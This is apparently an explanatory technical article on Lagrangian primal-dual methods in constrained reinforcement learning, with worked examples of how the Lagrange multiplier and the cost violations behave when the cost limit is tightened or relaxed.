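# Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning when the constraint limit changes

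## The constrained problem and the loop that enforces a limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize reward while keeping the expected amount of a second quantity, the cost, under a limit. Reward measures success at the task, and cost measures something the designer wants to keep low, such as collisions or wear on a robot's joints. The standard mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 monograph. Lagrangian methods are among the most common algorithms for solving it. They subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight during training until the agent meets the limit.

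An operator may tighten or relax the limit during or after training. The Lagrange multiplier and the agent's behaviour then both have to adjust, and the agent can break the new limit while they do.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one of the simpler tasks, a robot drives around an arena towards a goal, which jumps to a new place each time the robot reaches it. The arena also contains hazards, which are circles on the ground. The robot can drive through them, but each time step it spends inside one incurs a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, ran this task with a limit of 25, so the robot may spend an average of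 up to 25 steps per episode in hazards. A single slow crossing can use up several of these steps. Ray and colleagues leave the limit to the human designer rather than fixing it in the environment.

Formally, a CMDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function, a cost function and a limit d. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its reward return J_R(π) is the expected total reward per episode, and its cost return J_C(π) is the expected total cost. (Some papers discount later steps or take an average per step.) The problem is then:

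maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

With several kinds of cost there is one limit for each, but a single cost is enough to show how the method works.

The limit applies to the expected cost return, so a robot that spends 50 steps in hazards in half its episodes and none in the others has a cost return of 25 and satisfies the constraint. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, note that the optimisation is much harder because costs arise at single steps while the constraint covers the whole episode. The best policy may also have to randomise, as *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) notes, citing Altman. If a short route costs 50 and a detour costs nothing, always taking the short route breaks a limit of 25 and always taking the detour leaves it unused, but taking the short route half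 the time meets it exactly.

### The Lagrangian

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each unit of cost and use ordinary reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine before training and the pay per trip is high, reckless driving may be profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. Ray and colleagues add that there is no known conversion from a desired safety level to the right penalty that a designer could check before training.

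The adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier λ, a non-negative number that enters the objective as follows:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

This expression is the Lagrangian. Minimising it over λ encodes the constraint. If a policy's cost return exceeds d, L falls without bound as λ grows. If the cost return is below d, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward return. Maximising this minimum over policies therefore excludes every policy that breaks the limit and ranks the others by reward.

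*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for problems with bounded rewards and costs in which some policy stays strictly below the limit. In these problems, maximising over π and then minimising over λ gives the best reward return that the limit allows. The theorem does not cover how an algorithm reaches this optimum, so the algorithm may break the limit many times on the way.

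The proof uses the fact that, for any two policies, there is a third whose reward and cost returns are a chosen weighted average of theirs. A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly, but Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting loss by a quantity proportional to the network's approximation error. Other changes to the problem weaken the result more. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval and the policy must meet the limit in the worst case. The two orders of optimisation then give different values, and the difference disappears only when the interval shrinks to a point.

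### One iteration of the primal-dual method

A primal-dual method searches for the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) together. In the version that Stooke and colleagues use, each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the total cost per episode to estimate J_C.
3. Replace λ by [λ + α(J_C − d)]₊.
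4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on reward minus λ times cost, with the new λ.

The constant α is the dual step size. If α is 0.01, the multiplier λ is 0.5 and the robot averages 35 hazard steps against a limit of 25, λ rises to 0.6. Each hazard step then subtracts 0.6 from the robot's reward instead of 0.5. If the average had been 15, λ would have fallen to 0.4.

The brackets with the subscript plus denote projection, which sets a negative result to zero. If λ were 0.05 and the robot averaged 15 hazard steps, the sum would be −0.05, and without projection the algorithm would reward the robot for entering hazards.

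Step 4 can use most reinforcement learning algorithms. Stooke and colleagues divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, because a large multiplier otherwise produces very large changes in the policy. Implementations also differ in how far they train the policy between multiplier updates. The algorithm of Paternain and colleagues trains the policy to near its best for the current λ before updating λ again. In their test on a grid world with a safe and an unsafe bridge, computing the best policy exactly at every iteration practically eliminated the gap to the true optimum. When they took one gradient step per iteration instead, the gap shrank more slowly and some of it remained. Full training at every multiplier usually takes too much computation, so implementations commonly update the policy and λ in parallel, and the policy is then rarely the best one for the current λ.

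### A running example

These dynamics are easy to follow by hand if the policy is a single number θ instead of a neural network. For example, θ could be the speed at which the robot drives. The reward return is θ − θ²/2 and the cost return is θ. Without a limit, the best choice is θ = 1, which gives a reward return of 0.5. With a limit d between 0 and 1, the best choice is θ = d, because the reward return rises until θ = 1.

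The slope of the Lagrangian with respect to θ is 1 − θ − λ. With a policy step size η, the two update rules are, in order:

λ ← [λ + α(θ − d)]₊

θ ← θ + η(1 − θ − λ)

Both stop changing when θ = d and λ = 1 − d. This value of λ is the optimal multiplier λ*(d), which depends on the limit.

When d = 0.5, θ and λ both rest at 0.5. If the limit then drops to 0.3 and both step sizes are 0.1, the first update raises λ to 0.52, and the policy update that follows lowers θ to 0.498. After this full iteration, the cost is still 0.198 above the limit. The new resting values are θ = 0.3 and λ = 0.7.

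### Where the limit enters, and what it leaves alone

In the four steps above, d appears only in step 3. The policy update doesn't include d because λd is the same for every policy and so doesn't affect the direction of the update. Stooke and colleagues write training as a control system in which the next policy depends on the current policy and λ, while λ depends on the measured costs and d. A new limit therefore affects the policy only through the multiplier, which is why θ moves only slightly at first in the example.

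The same separation leaves much of what the agent has learned intact. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms usually train critics, which are networks that predict future reward or cost. Stooke and colleagues keep separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change rapidly, and a single critic for reward minus λ times cost would go out of date whenever λ changed. Neither of the separate critics' predictions involves the limit.

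When only the limit changes, every policy keeps the same reward return and cost return, but different policies become acceptable. If the environment or cost function changes, for example because the hazards grow or the designer starts counting contact with other objects as a cost, the same policy has a different cost return, and the cost critic has to learn again. A new task changes the reward return. The multiplier update does not distinguish between a change in the limit and a change in the cost return. If both start at 25, lowering the limit to 15 or raising the cost return to 35 produces a violation of 10 and the same step in λ.

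*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an example of a changed environment from simulated diabetes control, where satisfying a constraint in training did not prevent violations on unseen patients. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) changes the cost distribution partway through an experiment. After the change, it learns the penalty and the successor representation, which summarizes the states a policy will go on to visit, in separate phases. The region the agent can safely use differs between the cost layouts, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Neither experiment isolates the effect of a new limit.

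During training, a designer may change the limit because the first choice turned out badly. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) has an adjustable bound that can make the requirements on the same task stricter or looser. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter. It normally sets limits task by task, but it also tries a uniform limit of 20. Under that limit, returns fell to near zero for all four methods in the Push and Button tasks, where a robot moves a box or presses buttons. The Lagrangian baseline met the limit in both tasks, with costs of 19.82 and 18.50, but its returns were only 1.81 and 2.62. The paper compares settings and doesn't change the limit within a run, but a designer who saw such results would have good reason to relax the limit and continue training.

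In deployment, the limit can tighten because the agent has already used part of its cost budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets an allowance for the next action by dividing the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps, then scaling the result for local traffic density. Without the traffic factor, a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps gives an initial allowance of 0.025 per step. If the first 500 steps use 20, the allowance drops to 0.01. A safety filter replaces any action whose cost exceeds the allowance, without updating a multiplier. The rule suits graded costs better than the hazard cost in Safety Gym, where a single step in a hazard costs 1 and would almost always exceed the allowance.

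### Signed and positive violation

Judging how well an algorithm keeps to a limit requires summing its violations over many updates, which can be done in two ways. Let the cost return at update k be J_C,k and the limit in force at that update be d_k. The signed violation is the sum of J_C,k − d_k, so safe updates offset unsafe ones. The positive violation is the sum of max(0, J_C,k − d_k), which counts only the excesses over the limit.

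Suppose the limit is 25 and four successive policies have the following cost returns:

| Update | Cost return | Signed difference | Positive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | +15 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 28 | +3 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | −13 | 0 |
| Sum | | 0 | 18 |

The signed violation is zero although two of the four policies broke the limit, one of them by 15 steps per episode. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) object to the signed measure in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* because driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for crashing the vehicle in the previous one. The positive sum is never smaller than the signed sum, as *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes, so a guarantee on the positive sum is stronger.

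Stooke and colleagues score their training runs by positive violation. Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate, the average cost per step over all of training, because they say equal total costs usually mean equal risk. They concede that a run with large oscillations can have the same cost rate as a steady one. If the limit is fixed and episodes have equal length, keeping the cost rate at or below d divided by the episode length is the same as keeping the signed violation at or below zero, so costs below the limit again offset costs above it. The cost rate also doesn't include the limit, so it is a poor guide when the limit changes during the run.

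Each update adds α times the present violation to the multiplier λ, so without projection the total change in λ equals α times the signed violation. In the table, with α = 0.01 and a starting value of 0.5, λ goes to 0.65, 0.60, 0.63 and back to 0.50. Projection can only raise λ, so the signed violation is never more than the net change in λ divided by α. If an algorithm keeps λ within fixed bounds, its signed violation is therefore bounded however long it runs, even if its policies keep swinging across the limit.

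## How the right multiplier depends on the limit

When the limit changes, how far the multiplier has to move depends on how much reward the agent gives up to meet the limit. Let V*(d) be the highest reward return of any policy whose cost return is at most d. In the running example, θ is a speed and cannot be negative, so V*(d) = d − d²/2 for limits between 0 and 1. Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the best reward return from 0.375 to 0.255. The optimal multiplier λ*(d) is the slope of V* at d, which is the reward the agent could gain per unit increase in the limit.

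### Why the multiplier is a slope

V* never falls as d rises, because a policy that meets one limit also meets every looser limit. V* is also concave, so each unit increase in d adds at most as much reward as the one before. Concavity follows from the averaging property behind the duality theorem of Paternain and colleagues. They prove this property using the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair, because both returns are linear in these shares. Suppose one policy is best under a limit of 10 and another under a limit of 30. A policy whose shares are the average of theirs has a cost return of at most 20 and a reward return halfway between theirs, so V*(20) is at least halfway between V*(10) and V*(30). *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) also proves strong duality through concavity, for deterministic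 policies in continuous spaces.

The link to the multiplier follows from strong duality. At λ*(d), no policy has a Lagrangian above V*(d). Now take the best policy for some other limit d′. Its reward return is V*(d′) and its cost return is at most d′, so

V*(d′) ≤ V*(d) + λ*(d)(d′ − d).

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ*(d) that touches the curve at d and never falls below it. Where V* is smooth, the tangent is the only such line. At a corner there are many, and any slope between the left and right slopes is an optimal multiplier. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) derives the same range of slopes for a different problem, in which a learner minimises a cost subject to a required confidence level.

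Concavity also means that the optimal multiplier never falls when the limit is tightened or rises when it is relaxed. In the running example, the slope is 1 − d, which matches the optimal multiplier found earlier. When the limit drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the old multiplier of 0.5 gives an estimated reward loss of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which is less than the true loss of 0.12. When the limit is relaxed, the same calculation overestimates the gain.

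### Loose, active and infeasible limits

The running example has three regimes:

| Limit d | Regime | Best θ | V*(d) | λ*(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | loose | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | active | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | active | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | active | 0.3 | 0.255 | 0.7 |
| −0.1 | infeasible | none | none | none |

The best speed without a limit has a cost of 1, so for any limit of 1 or more the curve is flat and the optimal multiplier is zero. Tightening the limit from 1.2 to 1.1 therefore doesn't change the optimal multiplier. Tightening it from 1.2 to 0.8 raises the optimal multiplier from 0 to 0.2, and the whole rise happens between 1 and 0.8. When the limit returns to 1.2, the multiplier has to fall back to zero. If it falls slowly, the agent drives more cautiously than it needs to and loses reward, but it doesn't break the limit.

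When the limit is active, the best policy uses everything the limit allows, so any change in the limit requires a different policy. In this example, the multiplier has to change too.

An infeasible limit is below the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. If a robot starts inside a hazard and needs at least five steps to get out, it cannot meet a limit of 3. Every policy then exceeds the limit by at least 2, so the best value of the Lagrangian keeps falling as λ grows, and no finite multiplier is optimal. The standard update keeps raising λ while the limit is infeasible, a problem known as windup. The designer has to loosen the limit or change the task. A finite λ* then exists again, but λ may be far above it by then.

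The theorem of Paternain and colleagues assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit, which fails when the limit equals the lowest achievable cost. In the running example, a multiplier still works at this boundary, since any value of 1 or more keeps the speed at zero when d = 0. In other problems, the slope of V* grows without bound as the limit approaches the lowest achievable cost.

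### Why a fixed penalty fits only one limit

With a fixed λ, the best speed in the running example is 1 − λ, whatever the limit. Setting λ to 0.5 therefore gives a speed of 0.5, which is right for a limit of 0.5. If the limit drops to 0.3, the agent exceeds it by 0.2 for as long as λ stays the same. If the limit rises to 0.8, the agent earns 0.105 less reward than it could.

The right penalty also depends on the environment. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, studies software that bids for online advertising space and should spend a target budget over the day. The multiplier is the shadow price of that budget, meaning the value of one more unit of it. Traffic, competition and the chance that an advertisement leads to a sale all change between night and the evening peak, so the right price changes too. In a local model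 around an active constraint, Baelde obtains

λ* = ab/c².

Here a is the curvature of the reward, c is the rate at which cost rises with the policy parameter, and b is the amount by which the agent would exceed the limit if it ignored cost. The running example has a = c = 1 and b = 1 − d. Suppose the hazards become denser, so that each unit of speed adds 2 to the cost instead of 1, and the limit stays at 0.5. Then b = 1.5 and c² = 4, so the optimal multiplier falls from 0.5 to 0.375. An agent that kept the old multiplier of 0.5 would stop moving, because each unit of speed would now incur twice the penalty. Doubling the reward doubles a, which doubles the optimal multiplier.

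For simulated robots, the best evidence comes from Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, using ten random seeds for each multiplier. They estimated V* for each task by plotting final return against final cost. In the Circle task, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it, so lowering the limit from 150 to 100 should reduce return only slightly, while lowering it from 20 to 10 should reduce it a lot. In the Button task, the slope is roughly constant. The multiplier that brought the cost to the limit varied with both the task and the limit.

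One of Spoor and colleagues' curves, for Hopper (a one-legged robot with a velocity constraint), conflicts with the theory. It is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. Policies that each exactly maximise reward minus a fixed multiple of cost would trace a concave curve, which cannot become steeper again as cost rises. Incomplete training or noise probably explains the shape, and they suspect that smoothing over high-variance seeds caused some smaller irregularities in the same task. They also rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient during training, so their λ is a relative weight and its value should not be read as the slope of the curve.

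A multiplier chosen for a specific limit often missed that limit. Spoor and colleagues picked the best fixed value for each limit from their sweep and trained with it. In the Goal task, the average costs were close to the limits, at 8.49 for a limit of 10 and 25.48 for a limit of 25. The return rose from 5.80 to 23.80, or about 1.06 per unit of additional cost. But in Circle, the multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 gave a cost of only 4.75, and in the Ant velocity task, the one chosen for a limit of 400 gave a cost of 506. A designer who sets λ by hand would have to repeat the sweep for each new limit and still check the result.

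### When many limits share one multiplier

In the running example, each active limit has its own multiplier, and each multiplier has its own best policy. This is no longer true when the agent chooses among a few distinct actions. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) gives an example with two actions, where A has a predicted reward of 10 and cost of 5, and B has a predicted reward of 9 and cost of 1. The agent prefers A when λ is below 0.25 and B when λ is above 0.25. No value of λ makes a mixture of the two strictly better than both.

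In the simplest case, one action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the other has neither. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, its reward return and cost return are both p. The best policy under a limit d between 0 and 1 is p = d, so V*(d) = d and the slope is 1 throughout. Tightening the limit from 0.5 to 0.3 therefore leaves λ* at 1. Only the policy has to change, from taking the first action half the time to taking it 30% of the time.

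Knowing that λ* = 1 does not help find this mix, because the Lagrangian p − λ(p − d) equals d for every p when λ = 1. If λ is slightly below 1, always acting is best, and if it is slightly above, never acting is best. With a limit of 0.3 and an algorithm that finds the best policy at each multiplier, λ rises by 0.7α after each update with the costly action and falls by 0.3α after each update without it. It therefore hovers around 1, and the policy switches between always acting and never acting. The rises and falls balance if 30% of the policies always act, so the average cost is exactly 0.3 although no single policy has that cost. The cumulative signed violation stays bounded, but the cumulative positive violation grows by an average of 0.21 per update throughout training.

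In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested an equivalent problem with two actions. One action earned the reward and the other counted towards a requirement of 0.7, so the best policy again takes the rewarded action 30% of the time. They used a standard primal-dual method with natural policy gradient, which adjusts each policy step to the geometry of the action probabilities. The policies oscillated over 1,000 updates. The usual convergence guarantees for such methods apply to a mixture that picks at random from all the stored policies. Lu and colleagues object that storing them takes a lot of memory and that any single policy in the mixture may break the constraint badly.

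With more actions, V* consists of several straight pieces. Adding a third action with reward 0.8 and cost 0.5 to the two-action case gives V* a slope of 1.6 for limits below 0.5 and 0.4 for limits above it. Tightening the limit from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the multiplier at 0.4, while tightening it from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the multiplier to 1.6. At exactly 0.5, any multiplier from 0.4 to 1.6 is optimal, and the agent takes the third action every time. The size of a change in the limit therefore predicts the size of the change in λ poorly. V* is piecewise linear for any finite CMDP, although with many states and actions the pieces may be so short that the curve looks smooth.

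### Entropy makes the multiplier informative

Many reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. In the two-action case with a bonus weight of 0.1, the agent maximises

p + 0.1[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], subject to p ≤ d.

Setting the slope of the Lagrangian to zero and p to d gives

λ*(d) = 1 − 0.1 ln(d/(1 − d)).

The optimal multiplier is 1.00 at d = 0.5 and about 1.085 at d = 0.3. Each value of λ now has one best mix, and the agent can move from the old mix to the new one as λ rises by 0.085. The multiplier grows without bound as the limit approaches zero, but it grows slowly and is only 1.46 at d = 0.01.

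The probability of acting remains very sensitive to λ. At a limit of 0.3, using a multiplier of 1.05 instead of 1.085 raises it from 0.30 to 0.38. With a bonus weight of 0.01, a change of less than 0.01 in λ would move the probability from 0.5 to 0.3, so a coarse update step could skip that range. A larger weight makes the right multiplier easier to find, but in problems with more choices it also pulls the policy away from the highest-reward one.

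*A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) proves the general result. With the entropy bonus, only one policy maximises the Lagrangian at each λ. The dual function, which gives this maximum as a function of λ, therefore has a well-defined gradient, and the gradient changes at a bounded rate. The proof requires an assumption about how widely the agent visits the states. Lu and colleagues give convergence guarantees without such an assumption.

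In their two-action test, they set the entropy weight to 0.01 and also shrank the multiplier slightly at each update. They report that after 950 updates of both the policy and the multiplier, and 50 more of the policy alone, the method converged to zero violation with no loss of reward. The shrinkage should still leave a small violation, because the multiplier stops changing only when the cost exceeds the limit by enough to offset the shrinkage. At their settings, that excess is about 0.01.

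### A problem that no fixed multiplier solves

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same difficulty in a sequential task with two constraints. An agent moves between a base, R0, and two regions it must monitor, R1 and R2. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at every step solves the problem, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

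The constraints here are minimum requirements, so the multipliers act as bonuses. Each step is worth 1 at the base, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2, apart from a constant. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time in the two regions to meet the requirements. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays in R1 forever, and likewise for R2 if λ₂ is the larger. The optimal multipliers are λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. At these values every step is worth the same, so every policy maximises the Lagrangian, including one that never leaves R1, and a learner with fixed multipliers could find the right policy only by luck.

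The problem remains when the requirements change. As long as the two required shares add up to more than a half and less than 1, the best possible share of time at the base is 1 minus their sum, and both optimal multipliers stay at 1. Moving from a third each to 0.4 for R1 and 0.3 for R2 therefore requires a different policy under the same multipliers. Requirements of 0.2 each don't reduce the best possible reward, and both optimal multipliers are zero. Even then, a policy that alternates between the base and R1 earns the full reward but never visits R2.

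Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. For any fixed multipliers, the agent faces an ordinary decision problem, which always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. So if the constrained problem can be solved only by randomising, at least two policies must tie at the optimal multipliers. When they ran an ordinary primal-dual method on the monitoring task, the policy kept switching between leaving R1 at once and staying there, and it met the requirements only on average over time. They therefore keep updating the multipliers while the trained agent operates, so that the switching produces the required shares.

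## What the standard multiplier update does after the limit changes once

When the limit in the running example drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the resting point of the two updates moves at once from θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 to θ = 0.3 and λ = 0.7. The multiplier rises as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so it is well above 0.7 by the time the cost reaches 0.3. The excess penalty then pushes the speed below 0.3, the multiplier falls, and both variables oscillate around their new values before they settle.

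### The two updates as a damped oscillator

*Constrained Differential Optimization* (Platt and Barr, 1988) explains these swings for neural networks that must satisfy an equality constraint. It treats the updates as continuous in time, which is accurate when both step sizes are small, and combines them into a single equation of motion. The derivation is short when the policy has one parameter.

Let a be the curvature of the reward and c the rate at which cost rises with θ, as in Baelde's local model. Let x be the distance of θ above its new resting value and ℓ the distance of λ above its own. If one update takes one unit of time, then

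dx/dt = −η(ax + cℓ)

dℓ/dt = αcx.

The multiplier grows at α times the excess cost, which is cx. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²x/dt² + ηa(dx/dt) + ηαc²x = 0.

A weight on a spring with friction obeys the same equation. The multiplier acts as the spring, pulling the policy back towards the limit with strength ηαc², and the curvature of the reward acts as the friction, ηa. Changing the limit moves the spring's resting position but leaves the weight where it was.

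Solutions of the form e^(st) have s = −ηa/2 ± √(η²a²/4 − ηαc²). They oscillate when the expression under the root is negative, which means

r = α/η > a²/(4c²).

At or below this ratio, the policy gradually approaches the new limit without passing it. Above it, the policy swings around the limit. The swings shrink at a rate of ηa/2 per update, and with light friction their frequency is close to c√(ηα) radians per update. A larger dual step size therefore makes the swings faster but doesn't shorten the time they take to die out.

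Platt and Barr show that the swings die out by defining an energy, ½(dx/dt)² + ½ηαc²x² in the one-parameter case. This energy changes at the rate −ηa(dx/dt)², so it cannot rise while a is positive. In their general version, the friction comes from the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the constraint, so a higher multiplier adds friction if the cost curves upwards with θ.

If neither the reward nor the cost is curved, nothing damps the oscillations. This is the case in the earlier two-action example, where both returns equal p, the probability of taking the costly action. Platt and Barr saw similar behavior when they used the method to decode noisy signals. Their objective was linear, and the oscillations did not die out until they added a penalty term. An entropy bonus also adds curvature, about 0.48 at p = 0.3 with a weight of 0.1.

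The equation for ℓ also explains why the multiplier peaks after the cost does. The multiplier rises whenever the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost falls back to the limit. Without friction, this happens a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaks, and friction makes the delay slightly longer. Stooke and colleagues observed the quarter-cycle lag while training a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons under a cost limit of 200, where the cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training. They regard the lag as typical of a badly tuned integral controller, which responds only to accumulated error. With the standard update, they saw oscillations, or overshoot with slow settling, in most of the Safety Gym environments.

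The continuous equations leave out the order of the updates. Baelde analyses a version in which the policy and the multiplier each update using the other's old value. The swings then shrink at a rate of only about η(a − αc²)/2, and they grow if αc² exceeds a. With α = 0.04 and a = 1, the swings would grow if each unit of speed added more than 5 to the cost. In the running example, λ updates first and the policy then uses the new λ. With this order, the friction stays close to ηa and αc² doesn't need to be less than a, although η must still be small.

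### Tightening and relaxing the limit

The running example has a = c = 1, so it oscillates when r exceeds 0.25. With η = 0.01 and α = 0.04, r is 4. A full cycle takes about 324 updates, and each half-cycle reduces the swing by 56%. If the agent is at rest under a limit of 0.5 and the limit drops to 0.3, the cost after t updates is

θ(t) = 0.3 + 0.2e^(−0.005t)[cos(0.0194t) + 0.258 sin(0.0194t)].

Relaxing the limit from 0.3 to 0.5 produces the mirror image. The table follows both changes through their first cycle.

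| Update | Cost, 0.5 → 0.3 | λ, 0.5 → 0.3 | Cost, 0.3 → 0.5 | λ, 0.3 → 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 94 | 0.300 | 0.950 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 162 | 0.211 | 0.789 | 0.589 | 0.411 |
| 256 | 0.300 | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.611 |
| 324 | 0.339 | 0.661 | 0.461 | 0.539 |

After the limit tightens, the cost stays above it for 94 updates. The cost falls especially slowly at first, by only 0.004 in the first 10 updates, because λ has barely moved. By update 94, λ has reached 0.95, above its target of 0.70. The cost then drops to 0.211, and the agent gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. Around update 256, the cost rises above 0.3 again, starting a second, smaller violation. The positive violation totals about 16.2 over the whole readjustment.

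Relaxing the limit to 0.5 also leads to a violation, even though the agent starts with a cost of 0.3. λ falls throughout the 94 updates in which the cost is below the new limit, reaching 0.25 when it should be 0.5. Under this weak penalty, the speed keeps rising. The cost peaks at about 0.59 around update 162 and does not return to 0.5 until update 256. The positive violation is about 11.2, roughly 70% of the violation from tightening by the same amount.

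Stooke and colleagues raised the limit partway through training in two Safety Gym tasks, from 10 to 35 in one and from 50 to 100 in the other. In both, adding a term that responds to rising cost made the cost climb more gradually and reduced the overshoot. Overshoot after the limit is raised also occurs with neural network policies, but two tasks are too few to tell how common it is.

The equations are linear, so halving the change in the limit halves every excursion but doesn't affect the timing. Tightening the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 would also keep the cost above the limit for 94 updates. This proportionality fails once λ or the speed reaches zero.

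### The signed violation depends only on where λ starts and ends

Without projection, as noted earlier, the total change in λ equals α times the signed violation. If d is the new limit, and λ starts at the old optimal multiplier and settles at the new one, then

sum of (J_C,k − d) = (λ*new − λ*old)/α.

When the limit changes from 0.5 to 0.3, the total signed violation is 0.2/0.04 = 5. This is the total amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, 16.2, minus the total amount by which it falls below the limit, 11.2. Relaxing the limit gives a total signed violation of −5.

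The formula doesn't include the policy step size or the learning algorithm, so a better policy optimiser would change the path but not the total signed violation. The optimal multiplier is the slope of the best-reward curve V*, so the signed violation measures how much that slope changes between the two limits. If V* is straight between them, the signed violation is zero, however far the cost moves from the new limit during the transition.

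In the formula, doubling α halves the signed violation, so a large dual step size seems preferable. The next table shows how the positive violation changes with α when η stays at 0.01 and the limit again moves between 0.5 and 0.3.

| α | r | Updates until cost first meets the tighter limit | Signed violation, tightening | Positive violation, tightening | Positive violation, relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
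| 0.001 | 0.1 | never | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.0025 | 0.25 | never | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 242 | 20 | 27.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 94 | 5 | 16.2 | 11.2 |
| 0.08 | 8 | 63 | 2.5 | 14.5 | 12.0 |

In the top two rows, the cost approaches the tighter limit from above without reaching it. With α = 0.001, it is still 0.074 over the limit after 1,000 updates. But relaxing the limit causes no violation in these rows, because λ never falls below its new target.

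As α grows, the signed violation goes to zero and the positive violation approaches 2Δ/(πηa), or about 12.7, in both directions, as long as projection has no effect. Here Δ is the size of the change in the limit. Beyond a certain point, a faster multiplier therefore replaces one long violation with many short ones of nearly the same total size. Reducing the total further requires more friction, which in the standard method means a larger policy step size or a more curved reward.

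### When the formula fails

Projection is one reason the formula can fail. It can only raise λ, so when it acts, the true signed violation is lower than the formula predicts. For example, if the limit is relaxed from 0.3 to 0.9, the linear equations would take λ down to about −0.65 and the cost up to about 1.17. With projection, λ stops at zero, and the agent has no reason to go faster than 1, so the excess over the limit is never more than 0.1. The signed violation is below the −15 that the formula gives.

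The change in λ also depends on the optimiser. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, describes a multiplier update that uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. The guide's sample code has a limit of 25, a measured cost of 50 and a learning rate of 0.035. The plain rule would add 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.875 to λ. Adam's first step is about 0.035, and it would be about the same if the cost were 26 or 500. With Adam, the change in λ therefore no longer measures the accumulated violation.

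OmniSafe (2023), another library, lets the user choose any PyTorch optimiser for the multiplier and then resets a negative multiplier to zero. FSRL also supports the plain rule, using ordinary gradient steps when the user sets its proportional and derivative gains to zero.

The multiplier may also not have settled. If training stops at update 94 of the tightening example, λ has risen by 0.45 and the signed violation is 11.2 instead of 5. In the two-action example, λ never settles. Noise adds further error because the update uses the average cost of a batch of episodes, which can differ from the policy's true cost return.

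Experiments that report only final averages cannot rule out continued oscillation, because a cost that swings evenly around the limit has the same average as one that has settled there. Spoor and colleagues tested the standard update in OmniSafe with ten random seeds per setting and averaged the cost over the last 5% of training. In the Goal task, the mean cost was 9.06 for a limit of 10 and 25.52 for a limit of 25. In the Circle task with a limit of 25, it was 19.94, with a standard deviation of 7.73 across seeds. Each run kept the same limit throughout, so these results do not show how the update readjusts after the limit changes.

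### Step sizes in theory and in code

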